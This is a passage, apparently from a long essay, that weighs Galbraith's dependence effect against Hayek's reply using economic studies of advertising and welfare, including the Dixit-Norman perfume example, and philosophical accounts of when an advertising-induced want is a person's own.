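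Television reached American homes in the years just before Galbraith wrote *The Affluent Society*. *Did watching television put Americans in debt?* (2011), by Matthew Baker and Lisa George of Hunter College, draws on surveys of household finances from 1946 to 1958 and reports that people borrowed more to buy durable goods where television appeared. This fits Galbraith's description of the period well, but television brought programmes as well as commercials. A family might have wanted a refrigerator because they saw one in a comedy, which would be passive want creation and not the work of the refrigerator's maker.

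People may also spend more without acquiring any new want. Couture, Smit and Zamarripa, in *Political Advertising, Expectations, and Household Consumption*, compared places on either side of American media-market borders during political campaigns. Each additional standard deviation of advertising with a positive economic theme raised weekly spending on non-durable goods by 0.24 per cent, although the advertisements did not promote those goods. They plausibly made people more confident about the economy, which led them to buy more of what they already liked.

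The evidence about total spending therefore supports Galbraith more than the evidence about brands does, but it is much less certain. An effect near the middle of Molinari and Turino's range would mean that about 6 per cent of consumption depends on advertising. That is enough to matter for an argument about the last portion of output, though it is far less than the difference between a poor country and a rich one. It would not weaken Hayek's reply much, since he could still ask why the extra 6 per cent should be worthless.

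None of these studies measures the wants people pick up from one another without advertising, and those wants may be the larger part of the dependence effect.

### Leaving people better or worse off

Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, compared advertising spending with life satisfaction in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. They used surveys in which slightly more than 900,000 people rated their satisfaction with life on a four-point scale. They looked at changes within countries, allowing for people's age, marriage and employment, for national income and unemployment, and for changes common to all countries in a given year. When advertising rose in a country, life satisfaction there tended to fall over the next few years.

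They estimate that doubling advertising would lower satisfaction by 3 per cent, or 0.09 points. This is about half the difference they associate with being married and a quarter of the difference associated with being unemployed. The estimate is slightly too high, because their equation uses the natural logarithm of advertising. The logarithm of two is about 0.69, so their coefficient of 0.097 implies that a doubling would lower satisfaction by about 0.07 points. That is still a sizeable effect for a whole population.

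The number of people surveyed makes the study look more conclusive than it is. Each country has only one advertising figure per year, so the comparison rests on fewer than 900 combinations of country and year. Other changes in those countries at the same time, such as in household debt or inequality, could have affected both advertising and satisfaction. Michel and colleagues say that a strictly causal interpretation is not possible, though they checked that past satisfaction does not predict advertising.

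They also found large and significant negative effects only for newspapers and magazines, not for television, radio or cinema. This is odd if advertising makes people unhappy by arousing their desires, because television would presumably do that at least as well as a newspaper.

If the relationship is causal, it supports Galbraith's picture of people who acquire wants faster than they can satisfy them. Hayek's objection would still stand, since he never claimed that acquiring a taste makes people more satisfied with their lives. But a causal relationship would pose a problem for economists who defend advertising by saying that it helps people get what they want.

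Unlike the European study, a long-running experiment at Facebook assigns people at random. Since 2013 the company has withheld advertisements from the newsfeeds of 0.5 per cent of its users, chosen at random when they join. In the spring of 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,083 people in thirteen countries, some from this group and some who saw advertisements as usual. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and said that a randomly chosen few of those who accepted would really receive the offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

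The median user without advertisements would have accepted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user with them $31.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with advertisements lowering the value of Facebook by as much as $3.06 a month or raising it by as much as $1.25. So if advertisements make Facebook less pleasant for the typical user, the loss is probably no more than a tenth of Facebook's value to that person.

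Users who saw advertisements also spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell whether the advertisements sent users to other websites or replaced posts that would have kept them reading. Four of the paper's seven authors were employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, and had a financial interest in the company. A fifth had worked there during the research.

The experiment is good evidence about whether advertisements annoy people, but that was not Galbraith's complaint. Suppose a man sees a Facebook advertisement for a motorcycle, buys one on credit, and spends two years working overtime to pay for it. He may value Facebook as much as before, or even more because he found the motorcycle there. If he values it more, the created want would appear in the experiment's results as a benefit of advertising.

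The people in the group without advertisements still watched television, walked past billboards and visited friends who had bought the advertised goods. Comparing them with other users shows the effect of one person no longer seeing advertisements in one place, but Galbraith was writing about a whole society. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that removing the advertisements for everyone would also change products and prices. They cite Deisenroth and others, who found that when digital advertising became less effective in the United States, markets became more concentrated and prices rose. This favours Hayek's picture of advertising as part of the competition between producers. Molinari and Turino's model implies the opposite, that advertising raises firms' average markup over cost by nearly 2 per cent, but this result follows partly from the model's assumption that advertising persuades.

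Molinari and Turino also used their model to estimate how advertising affects the welfare of the whole country. The effect could have been positive, even though they assumed that advertising causes dissatisfaction. In the model, firms with some monopoly power charge too much, so people buy and work less than would be best for them, and advertising could have helped by encouraging them to buy more. Molinari and Turino found that it instead led people to buy and work too much. People worked 7 per cent more than in an economy where firms had no monopoly power, but consumed only 2 per cent more.

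To estimate the loss from advertising, they had to choose which tastes to measure it by. The loss equals 5.3 per cent of consumption if measured by the tastes people would have without advertising, and 1.2 per cent if measured by the tastes people have with it. Including the years of adjustment after a ban raised these figures to 7.6 and 2.8 per cent, but the range for the second then included a small gain from advertising.

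## How to measure welfare when tastes change

Molinari and Turino got two estimates of the loss from advertising because they used two taste standards. A taste standard is the set of tastes by which an economist judges whether a change makes people better or worse off. Usually nobody notices this choice. If bread gets cheaper and people's tastes stay the same, for example, there is only one set to use. But a man who buys a motorcycle because of an advertisement may be worse off by the tastes he had before he saw it and better off by the tastes he has afterward.

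In a 1928 paper, Dorothea Braithwaite addressed this problem by treating people's demand before the advertising as a record of their "true" preferences. She showed that, by this standard, a monopolist's advertising can benefit consumers only if the price falls. Otherwise they buy extra units that are worth less to them than they pay. The price might fall if larger sales made production cheaper, but even then consumers might save less than they lose on the extra units.

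Hayek would have rejected Braithwaite's standard because it would give no weight to a taste for poetry acquired at school. Fifty years after Braithwaite, the economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman found a way to criticise advertising that did not depend on her choice of standard.

### One firm and two sets of tastes

Dixit and Norman (1978) allowed economists to use the tastes people had either before or after an advertising campaign, as long as they used the same tastes to measure welfare both before and after it.

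Suppose one firm makes all the perfume in a country, at a cost of $4 a bottle. If it sells $Q$ million bottles, it can charge $P = 10 - Q$ dollars each. It makes the most profit by selling 3 million at $7, which earns it $9 million. An advertising campaign costing $A$ million would make people willing to pay $2 more for every bottle, so that $P = 12 - Q$. The firm would then sell 4 million at $8 and earn $16 - A$ million. It will run the campaign if $A$ is less than 7.

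Economists judge the campaign by total surplus, which is what the bottles are worth to buyers minus the cost of making and advertising them. Judged by the old tastes, the first 3 million bottles were worth $25.5 million and cost $12 million to make, so the surplus was $13.5 million. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| In millions of dollars | Firm's profit | Total surplus, old tastes | Total surplus, new tastes |
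|---|---|---|---|
| Without the campaign | 9 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| With the campaign | 16 − A | 16 − A | 24 − A |
| Change if A = 3 | +4 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Change if A = 5 | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

If the campaign costs $3 million, it is a small waste by the old tastes and worthwhile by the new ones. If it costs $5 million, it is a waste by both, yet the firm gains $2 million. Any cost between $4.5 million and $7 million makes the campaign a waste by both tastes but profitable for the firm.

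The campaign can fail even when judged by the tastes it created, because those tastes also raise the value of the situation without the campaign, from $13.5 million to $19.5 million. Someone who now loves the perfume would also have loved the bottle she could have bought for $7 without the campaign, and she now pays $8 for it. Buyers as a group lose $4.5 million by their old tastes and $2.5 million by their new ones. Much of the firm's gain is a transfer from buyers, who pay an extra dollar on each of the 3 million bottles it would have sold anyway.

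Dixit and Norman's general result concerns small increases in advertising. If $\Delta \Pi$ is the change in the firm's profit and $\Delta P$ the rise in price, the change in total surplus is roughly

$$\Delta W \approx \Delta \Pi - Q\,\Delta P$$

by either set of tastes. A firm that maximises profit advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point $\Delta\Pi$ is zero, and if advertising raises the price, the last of it leaves society worse off. So the firm advertises too much.

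The old and new tastes give nearly the same value for a small change because they value only the extra bottles differently. Suppose a smaller campaign raised what people would pay by 20 cents a bottle instead of $2. The firm would sell another 100,000 bottles and would pay up to $610,000 for the campaign. Before subtracting its cost, the campaign would be worth $295,000 by the old tastes and $315,000 by the new.

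Dixit and Norman's argument against advertising is better than the origin argument because it works even if created wants count as much as any others. Even if economists judged perfume by the tastes of people who have learned to like it, as Hayek could insist, Dixit and Norman would still find too much advertising.

But it gives little support to Galbraith's claim that the last part of output would be worth nothing without advertising. The fourth million bottles cost $4 million to make and were worth $6.5 million to buyers even by their old tastes, so the claim is false here. The monopolist was making too little perfume before it advertised, and the extra output is the useful part of the campaign's effect, so the best policy for this country would be more perfume and less advertising.

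### If the price stays the same

The two sets of tastes agree only because the price rises. Suppose a city sells theatre tickets at their cost of $4 each, and demand is the same as for the perfume. People buy 6 million tickets. The city then advertises, and they buy 8 million at the same price. By the old tastes, the extra tickets are worth $6 million and cost $8 million, a loss of $2 million. By the new tastes, they are worth $10 million, a gain of $2 million. Unless the advertising costs more than $2 million, whether it brings a net gain or a net loss depends on which tastes are used.

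So it matters whether advertising usually raises prices, and Bagwell finds the evidence mixed. He describes a 1984 study in which John Kwoka compared American states that restricted advertising by optometrists with states that allowed it. Kwoka's results suggested that advertising lowered the price of an eye examination at firms that advertised and, to a lesser extent, at firms that did not.

Dixit and Norman found that a market with several firms could have too much advertising even if the advertising lowered the price. Each firm counts the customers it takes from its rivals as a gain, though the rivals lose them.

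Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found a different gap in Dixit and Norman's argument. Judged by the later tastes, their result holds only if the people who bought the product before the campaign were the ones who would value it most afterwards. Suppose a shop has one bottle left. Ruth would pay $7 for it and Helen $6, so Ruth buys it. If a campaign leaves Ruth unmoved but makes Helen willing to pay $12, Helen buys it instead. By the later tastes this is a gain of $5, because Helen now values the bottle at $12 and Ruth still values it at $7. Dixit and Norman's method misses the gain because it takes the bottle's value from the top of the later demand curve, which is $12 whoever has the bottle.

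Shapiro's objection weakens their result when welfare is measured by the later tastes, but not when it is measured by the earlier ones. It is also a point in favour of advertising that informs people. If Helen had always liked such perfumes but had never heard of this one, it is hard to see why her $12 should not count.

All these calculations also consider only one product at a time. Goddard (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, points out that people with fixed incomes can buy more of one thing only by buying less of another. The perfume buyers spend $32 million after the campaign instead of $21 million. If the extra $11 million would otherwise have gone to a firm that also charged well above its costs, that firm's lost sales offset some of the gain from selling more perfume.

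In some cases an economist need not choose between the old tastes and the new. Ian Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, imagines two groups who trade two goods. The first group uses up some of its goods to persuade the second to want what the first sells. If this improves the first group's terms of trade enough, it ends up with more of both goods than it would have without the persuasion, and the second ends up with less of both. The persuaded people are then worse off by their old tastes, by their new tastes, and by any other tastes in which more is better.

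### The bottles people would have bought anyway

In *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on Dixit and Norman's 1978 article, Franklin Fisher and John McGowan (1979) objected to the rule of judging both situations by the same tastes. They proposed to include advertising's direct effect on consumers. A woman may enjoy wearing a perfume more once her friends have seen it advertised and admire it, even if the perfume itself is the same. Dixit and Norman left out this added enjoyment for every bottle she would have bought anyway.

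On this view, we should compare the old situation, judged by the old tastes, with the new situation, judged by the new tastes. For the perfume, total surplus then rises from $13.5 million to $24 - A$ million. A $5 million campaign, which was a waste when judged by either fixed set of tastes, now produces a gain of $5.5 million. Nearly all the difference comes from counting $2 of extra enjoyment on each of the first 3 million bottles.

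This reverses the conclusion about how much firms advertise. Society would gain from any campaign that cost less than $10.5 million, but the firm will not pay more than $7 million, so it may advertise too little. Bagwell shows that the same can happen in more general models. A monopolist cannot charge buyers for all the extra enjoyment its advertising gives them, and if the advertising doesn't raise the price, the monopolist always advertises too little.

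Dixit and Norman (1979) replied in *Advertising and Welfare*, on the pages that followed. As Goddard explains, they assumed that advertising changes a person's utility function, the rule that ranks what she might consume, but is not itself a source of utility. The two demand curves then come from different utility functions, so subtracting a value on one curve from a value on the other does not measure a gain.

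Galbraith used his story of the roof and the loafers to mock economists for refusing to compare people's satisfaction before and after their tastes change. Dixit and Norman's argument against advertising relies on the same refusal. If economists could make this comparison, they could ask Galbraith's question about the roof, but they would also have to consider the advertiser's claim that people now enjoy their perfume more.

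Dixit and Norman had a good reason for the scruple. Demand for perfume shows how much people would pay for another bottle, but not whether the campaign made their lives better or worse apart from the bottles. Suppose the campaign also made people ashamed of how they smelled, whether or not they bought perfume, and let $h$ be the total cost of this shame in millions of dollars. Under Fisher and McGowan's comparison, the buyers' own surplus goes from 4.5 to $8 - h$, so they gain 3.5 if $h$ is zero and lose 1.5 if $h$ is 5. They buy the same number of bottles in both cases, so an economist cannot tell from the firm's sales figures which is true.

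Counting the direct effect therefore does not necessarily favour the advertiser. Goddard was discussing a paper by Julian Alston, James Chalfant and Nicholas Piggott, who included the direct effect in a study of Australian meat advertising. They estimated that consumers lost more than ten times as much as Dixit and Norman's method indicated, enough to turn a net benefit to society into a net loss.

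### Tastes like the Rocky Mountains

If tastes never changed, economists would not have to choose which tastes to use when measuring welfare. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker of the University of Chicago argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are simply there and are the same for everyone.

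To explain why people's behaviour changes, they distinguished between the goods people buy and the things people ultimately want. A household produces what it wants from goods, time and skill. Their main example is music. In simplified form, the amount of music appreciation $M$ that a person gets is

$$M = M(t, S)$$

where $t$ is the time she spends listening and $S$ is her skill as a listener, which grows with past listening and with education. An hour of opera gives a beginner little and an experienced listener a great deal. As her skill grows, each unit of appreciation costs her less time, so she consumes more of it. Alfred Marshall had said that hearing good music strengthens the taste for it. Stigler and Becker say that the taste stays the same and the cost of satisfying it falls.

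They treat heroin as the reverse. A user wants euphoria, and each dose reduces his ability to get euphoria from the next. If he is unwilling to give up much euphoria, he takes more and more heroin while enjoying less and less euphoria.

Advertising fits in as another ingredient. If a person buys an amount $X$ of a product and the firm advertises at level $A$, she gets

$$Z = g(A)\,X$$

of something she has always wanted, such as prestige, where $g$ rises with $A$. This is the complementary view of advertising in mathematical form. On this account, the old and new demand curves come from one utility function, so economists may subtract one surplus from the other as Fisher and McGowan wished. Douglas borrowed the same kind of model to defend Galbraith, by treating contrived wants as mistakes about what a product will do for the buyer.

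The weak point in using the model to judge advertising is that the buyer may be mistaken. Stigler and Becker write that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. Whether the belief is correct doesn't matter for predicting sales, but it matters for measuring welfare, because a woman who pays $8 for prestige that her friends don't grant her gets nothing for her money.

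Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their assumption "does not permit of direct proof", and they defended it by its usefulness in explaining behaviour. That defence is reasonable if an economist wants to predict how a tax will affect cigarette sales, but poor if the aim is to learn whether people are better off. A change in tastes and a rise in prestige can produce the same purchases, so predicting purchases correctly does not show which of them happened.

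The heroin example has a similar limit. Stigler and Becker say that a user who accurately foresees the consequences is better off than he would be if somebody stopped him. This follows from their assumptions, but it doesn't apply to a user who didn't foresee the consequences.

In 1993 Becker and Kevin Murphy put advertising directly into the utility function, as something people consume together with the product. It could be a good, which people would pay to see, or a bad, which they would pay to avoid. In both cases, more advertising makes the product more desirable. According to Bagwell, they explain commercial television as a trade in which broadcasters give viewers free programmes to make up for unpleasant advertisements. If viewers accept the trade and the product's price doesn't rise, more advertising leaves them better off.

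This improves on assuming that advertising does no harm, because it lets people show how much they dislike advertisements, but it works only if they can refuse to see them. As Bagwell notes, nobody can easily avoid an objectionable advertisement on the side of a city bus, and if firms can profit from such advertisements, the case that there are too many of them is stronger. A woman in the 1920s could have skipped the Listerine advertisements in her magazine, but she could not have avoided people who had read them and begun to notice her breath.

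Prestige raises the same difficulty. Steedman describes an advertisement which suggests that a product is in fashion. The suggestion may be false at first and become true because enough people believe it. In Becker and Murphy's terms, the buyers then get something extra for their money. But if the product is a coat, last year's coats are now out of fashion, and their owners lose something without having seen the advertisement or bought the new coat. An economist who adds up only the buyers' gains will overestimate the campaign's benefit.

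### Earlier tastes, later tastes or both

Steedman thinks it matters whether advertising changes people's beliefs about what a product does or changes what they care about. If people learn from an honest advertisement that one brand of sun cream prevents burning and another doesn't, and they switch brands, their later preference is the better guide to their welfare because the earlier one rested on a mistake. If an advertisement misleads them, the earlier preference is the better guide because the later one rests on a mistake.

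Even here, Steedman asks how an economist should combine two rankings into one judgement when one situation is slightly better than another by people's well-informed preferences but much worse by their ill-informed ones. If the ill-informed preference was only a mistake about which cream prevents burning, there seems little reason to give it any weight. People may still be disappointed at not getting what they wrongly thought was better, but that disappointment makes them worse off by either set of preferences.

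It is harder to choose between earlier and later tastes as the measure of welfare when an advertisement makes people care about having a tan, because they have learned nothing about the products and were not mistaken before. One reason to use the earlier tastes is that the seller did not create them to sell the products, but the later tastes are those of the people who will live with the result.

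A cautious rule would be to approve a change only if it is a gain by both sets of tastes, and to condemn it only if it is a loss by both. By this rule, we would approve the perfume campaign if it costs less than $2.5 million, condemn it if it costs more than $4.5 million, and make no judgment in between.

In the country without novels, the rule works better than using either set of tastes alone. Novels had some value by people's earlier tastes and a great deal by their later ones. Cigarettes may well have been a loss by the earlier tastes of people who wanted to stay healthy and keep their money. So the rule lets us approve of the printer but not of the tobacco company, without judging novels to be a higher pleasure.

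But judging by present tastes also fails to justify much of what schools do. By that standard, every compulsory poetry lesson makes a boy who would rather be outside worse off, even if he is glad of the lessons at forty. Anyone who favours the lessons has to give the boy's later tastes more weight, or say that poetry is good for him whatever he wants. Giving later tastes more weight, however, would also strengthen the tobacco company's case.

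### Debt and happiness

Some economists have tried to avoid the choice by asking how happy people are. *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness* (Dutt, 2008) uses research on happiness and a model of economic growth to defend Galbraith against three criticisms. Critics say that firms cannot create wants without consumers' consent, that people may be better off consuming more even if somebody created their wants, and that higher consumption makes people better off by increasing total demand, which keeps firms producing and workers employed.

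The last criticism concerns employment, which the perfume example leaves out. Galbraith wrote as if the extra goods were the only benefit of extra spending. If an advertising campaign for shampoo gets people to spend more during a slump, it may put someone back to work, and that person will be better off whatever the shampoo is worth.

Dutt's answer depends on where people get the money. His model divides the population into workers and capitalists, and capitalists save a larger share of their income. Advertising and other people's purchases lead workers to want more than they can pay for, so they borrow. At first the borrowing adds to demand. But as their debts grow, workers pay more of their income in interest to capitalists, which reduces demand because capitalists spend less of that money than the workers would have.

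Suppose, for example, that workers spend everything they earn and also borrow $100 million a year for ten years at 5 per cent interest. When they stop borrowing, they owe $1 billion and pay $50 million a year in interest. If the capitalists who receive the interest spend 60 per cent of it, their spending rises by $30 million while the workers' spending falls by $50 million. Total spending is then $20 million a year lower than if nobody had borrowed, and firms need fewer workers.

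Duesenberry's theory suggests that if everyone borrows to keep up with everyone else, nobody's relative position changes and nobody becomes happier, even while the borrowing lasts. Afterwards the workers have less to spend than before, and they fall further behind their creditors. Dutt concludes that Galbraith was right to deny that ever-rising consumption makes an affluent society better off.

The argument about demand is sound, but only under certain conditions. The fall in spending harms workers only if the economy has idle workers and factories. If firms borrow what the capitalists save and use it to build new plants, total demand may not fall. Workers also get lasting benefits from some of what they buy on credit, such as a refrigerator that keeps food cold long after the last payment. And the model is more about borrowing than about created wants, since workers who borrowed to pay for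 food or medicine would owe the same interest.

Happiness research does not quite avoid the choice of tastes either. Suppose a woman rates her life at seven out of ten, learns to love opera over the next five years, and rates it at seven again. Opera may have added nothing to her life, or she may now expect more from an evening out and so give the same number to a better life. To decide which, an economist has to compare her satisfaction before and after her tastes changed, the comparison Dixit and Norman refused to make.

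## Whether a want produced by advertising can be a person's own

Galbraith said that a person's urgent wants must be "original with himself", and Hayek answered that hardly any wants are. Someone who agrees with Hayek may still feel that a love of poetry belongs to a person in a way that a craving picked up from a commercial does not. In the 1980s several philosophers of business ethics tried to explain this difference without requiring wants to originate with the person. They asked whether a want is autonomous, meaning roughly that the person governs it and can count it as his own.

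Two imaginary people help compare their answers. Martin never cared for fizzy drinks until he had seen a year of commercials in which cheerful young people drank cola on a beach. He now has a cola every afternoon. He likes the taste, as he says, but he also drinks it because he associates it with being young, which he hasn't noticed. Paul is Hayek's poetry pupil, with some details added. He hated his compulsory lessons at twelve but later came to love poems, and at forty he is glad he had the lessons. By Galbraith's test, neither Martin's want nor Paul's is original.

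### Accepting a want

Robert Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, agreed with Hayek that a desire can come from a person's culture and still be his own. He wrote that he had not always liked Burgundy or the music of Satie, but that when he came to want them, the desires were truly his. He contrasted these desires with the urge to steal felt by a kleptomaniac who repudiates it and seeks treatment. That urge is foreign to the kleptomaniac even if nobody else gave it to him.

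Arrington explained the contrast with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have first-order desires for things, such as a cigarette, and second-order desires about those desires, such as a wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Arrington holds that a first-order desire is autonomous if the person also wants to keep it and act on it. Paul's love of poetry passes this test, at least at forty. Martin's taste for cola also passes if he thinks about it and is content to have it.

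Arrington thought that people would accept most desires induced by advertising as their own. His "most vivid demonstration" was that he often bought the same product again and again "without regret or remorse". But he says he also usually bought a bottle of A-1 Steak Sauce at the grocer's, even though he hated its repetitive commercial and disowned the desire it gave him. So repeat purchases alone do not show that a person accepts a want. A lack of regret is better evidence, but sales figures don't record it, and Martin may feel no regret only because he has never thought about the matter.

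Arrington also answered David Braybrooke, who had argued that consumers' present wants may not be their real ones, because they might want different things if they had better information and more choice. Arrington replied that every desire would change under some other conditions, since people in a tropical paradise would not want shelter. He overlooks a difference between information and other conditions. Moving to the tropics changes what a person needs, but learning the truth about a product only corrects what he believes about it, so if he would then stop wanting it, his want rested on a mistake.

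### Not wanting to be manipulated

Roger Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, used Arrington's own test against him. He argued that many people also want others not to manipulate them without their knowledge "for no good reason", and he counted this as a second-order desire. A want produced by such manipulation conflicts with that desire, however much the person enjoys satisfying it. Martin's taste for cola therefore fails the test. Crisp did not extend this objection to advertising that informs, because a man who reads about a clothes sale and buys a jacket he likes has made his own decision.

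The words "for no good reason" matter because people often accept hidden influence. Crisp gives the example of an actor whose body language affects an audience without their noticing, which they don't mind because it is part of being entertained. He distinguishes education from brainwashing in a similar way. A student can accept that she holds a belief because of her education and still hold it, while a victim of brainwashing could not accept the true explanation and keep the belief. Paul can say that he loves poetry because a teacher made him read it, and still love it, but Martin might find it harder to say that he loves cola because the people on the beach were young.

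Arrington had drawn a different line between teachers and brainwashers. On his account, someone controls another person's action only if he intends the action, his intention helps to bring it about, and he intends to ensure that all its necessary conditions are met. A brainwasher does this, but a teacher relies on her pupils' own interests, and an advertiser usually relies on desires that people already have, such as a desire for youth. Crisp replied with the example of an evil genius who puts electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig by linking the dance to the man's existing desire for power. By Arrington's conditions, the genius does not control the man, because he did not supply that desire. This is hard to believe, so an advertiser who uses existing desires may still control people.

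Crisp was less convincing about evidence. Repeat purchases, he said, may show only that advertising has been "supremely efficient" at inducing desires people cannot try to resist, because they don't know where the desires came from. If some people say they don't mind being manipulated, he suggested, this may itself be a sign of profound manipulation. He may be right in particular cases. But if he treats both repeat customers and people who don't mind being manipulated as possible victims, it is hard to see how Martin could show that his taste for cola was his own.

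Crisp also seems to have overestimated how well persuasion works. His clearest example was a New Jersey cinema that was supposed to have sold more ice cream by flashing advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice. Timothy Aylsworth (2020), in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, points out that attempts to replicate the experiment have failed and later researchers called it a hoax. Crisp says that persuasive advertising removes "the very conditions of choice". If it usually did, doubling a typical brand's television advertising should raise its sales by far more than the one per cent or so that economists have estimated.

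### Learning what to approve of

Richard Lippke, in *Advertising and the Social Conditions of Autonomy* (1989), thought that Crisp overestimated the power of advertisements in one way and underestimated it in another. *Notes on the Ethics of Advertising* (2008), a detailed outline of Lippke's paper, explains why. Most adults know that a commercial is meant to sell them something, and they can resist the message to buy it. But commercials also carry an implicit message about what a normal person owns, expects and hopes for. This message is harder to resist because nearly every commercial repeats it, people rarely hear anyone challenge it, and it reaches children before they can criticise it.

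Lippke describes the intended result, in a phrase Aylsworth quotes, as "uncritical acceptance of the consumer lifestyle". If advertising achieves this, Arrington's test shows very little. When Martin asks whether he is content to want cola, he judges by his idea of a good life, and he may have learned from thousands of commercials that people become happy by buying small pleasures. If so, he is unlikely to disapprove. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman makes the same point about theories that look only for harmony among a person's desires. Someone's desires can fit together perfectly even if others produced them all by manipulation.

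Hayek's objection applies here too, because everyone learns standards of judgement from other people. Paul approves of his love of poetry partly because his teachers taught him to admire people who read it. If approval counts only when it rests on standards nobody taught us, nobody's approval counts. Anne Cunningham made a similar objection to Andrew Sneddon, another critic of advertising. She said that by his standard almost any ideology, including Catholicism, would undermine a believer's autonomy. Aylsworth, who reports the exchange, thinks this may be unfair to Sneddon because autonomy comes in degrees.

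Lippke has a better answer, because he objects that advertising both teaches people values and weakens their ability to question what they have learned. According to the *Notes on the Ethics of Advertising*, he holds that full autonomy requires skill in evaluating arguments, knowledge of other ways of life, and freedom from manipulation. Commercials, by their example, encourage people to accept emotional appeals as proof and to ignore contrary evidence. A good poetry teacher instead shows Paul how to tell a good poem from a bad one, and he may end up disliking poems she admires. If she only made him repeat her opinions, his taste would be as doubtful as Martin's.

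This is a much better way to separate the poetry lesson from the commercial than asking where the want came from. It also does not favour schools over businesses, since a shop that lets customers compare its goods with a rival's helps them judge. But it depends on what years of commercials do to people's reasoning, which the economic studies of advertising and spending did not measure. One of the lessons in the outline even suggests the opposite effect, since commercials that teach that "one can't believe or trust what other people say" should make people warier of commercials.

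### Looking back at how a want formed

Christman begins by granting that no person is "self-made". He asks instead what a person thinks of the process that gave him a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions in full. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. He did not resist its development when he paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if he had paid attention.
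2. His lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. His reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Hayek's examples are compatible with this test, because a person can learn a want from others without objecting to how he learned it. The second condition also covers much of Lippke's concern. If commercials have damaged Martin's ability to reflect, his failure to resist them does not make the want his own.

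Aylsworth applied the test to advertising. One of his examples is a desire for Coca-Cola that depends on an unconscious association with youthful exuberance. He says he would repudiate such a desire if he learned how it had formed, so it is not his own. He thinks most desires produced by manipulative advertising also fail the test, because people do not typically want others to plant desires in them for profit.

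Aylsworth's version allows some manipulation, unlike Crisp's argument as Aylsworth reads it. He describes a woman named Samantha who has tried everything to give up smoking. She goes to a hypnotist, who works on an unconscious fear of hers, and she quits. Since she asked for help and does not mind how it works, her new desire not to smoke can be her own, even though it did not come from weighing reasons. Aylsworth also mentions that tobacco companies successfully fought graphic warning labels in US courts, where judges objected that the pictures aimed to arouse emotion and not to inform. But a smoker who wants to quit might welcome pictures that frighten him.

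Aylsworth admits that Crisp's phrase "for no good reason" may leave room for such cases. The two agree on much, but Aylsworth lets the person decide which reasons are good. If two people acquired the same taste from the same commercial and only one of them minded, only the one who minded would have a want that was not his own.

The test gives a strange result for Paul, who at twelve paid attention to what his teacher was doing and resisted. Taken literally, the first condition implies that his love of poetry is not his own, even though he has had it for most of his life. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) listed a similar problem among those that remained for his view. He wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the "crotchety old teacher" who taught him. By the same test, Martin's taste for cola would be his own if he laughed when he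 heard about the young people on the beach and said that he would have watched the commercials anyway.

Aylsworth often asks instead whether a person would reject the desire if he now reflected on how it had formed. At forty, Paul would not. This verdict is more sensible, but Paul is now judging the lessons partly by standards he acquired from them, and Lippke had the same worry about Arrington's test. Choosing between Paul's resistance as a boy and his approval as a man is much like choosing between earlier and later tastes when measuring welfare.

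| Test | Is Martin's taste for cola his own? | Is Paul's love of poetry his own? |
|---|---|---|
| Galbraith: it is original with him | No | No |
| Arrington: he accepts it on reflection | Yes | Yes, at forty |
| Crisp: nobody manipulated him into it unawares for no good reason | No | Yes |
| Lippke: he is able to question it | Doubtful | Yes, if the lessons taught him to judge for himself |
| Christman: he did not or would not have resisted as it formed | Probably not, unless he would not have minded | No, because he resisted |
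| Aylsworth: he would not reject it after learning how it formed | Probably not, unless he does not mind | Yes |

Aylsworth's test is probably the best of these, if we add Lippke's requirement that the person be able to criticise what he has learned. It allows Martin to find out how the commercials influenced him and then decide. If he can think clearly about them and still wants his cola, it is hard to see why the want would not be his own.

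But even then, the company created the want, so the circularity argument still applies. These philosophers improved only on the origin argument.

### Whether satisfying the want does him any good

A want can be a person's own and still be bad for him to satisfy. A man may know all the dangers of cigarettes, approve of his desire to smoke, and die of lung cancer. Conversely, if someone secretly hypnotised Martin into wanting vegetables, the want would not be his own, but eating them could do him good. So even if Crisp is right about Martin's taste for cola, it does not follow that the cola is worth nothing to him. Galbraith needs a claim of that kind to show that people would lose little by giving up such goods.

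According to *Desire-fulfillment theory*, welfare economists at first treated desires as signs of people's states of mind, and later came to think that satisfying preferences is what welfare consists in. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a simple philosophical theory of this kind. Each satisfied desire makes a person better off in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated desire makes him worse off:

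$$W=\sum_{\text{satisfied}} s_i-\sum_{\text{frustrated}} s_j$$

where $s$ is the strength of a desire. The theory counts only what a person wants for its own sake, and only while he still wants it.

The person in the example began with ten wants, six of them satisfied, and ended with thirteen, nine of them satisfied. If all the wants are equally strong, his welfare on this theory rises from $6-4=2$ to $9-4=5$. If advertisers gave him the three new wants but he still satisfied only the original six, his welfare would fall to $6-7=-1$. On this theory, advertising is bad if it only leaves people longing for things, but good if producers then satisfy the wants they create.

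Heathwood discusses "artificially aroused" desires. He imagines watching infomercials late at night because he cannot sleep, and ending up wanting nothing more than a Flowbee, a vacuum cleaner attachment that cuts hair. Critics of the theory say that getting one would not benefit him. Heathwood replies that this is often true and that the theory can explain why. The desire will often be gone by the time the Flowbee arrives, so there will be nothing left to satisfy.

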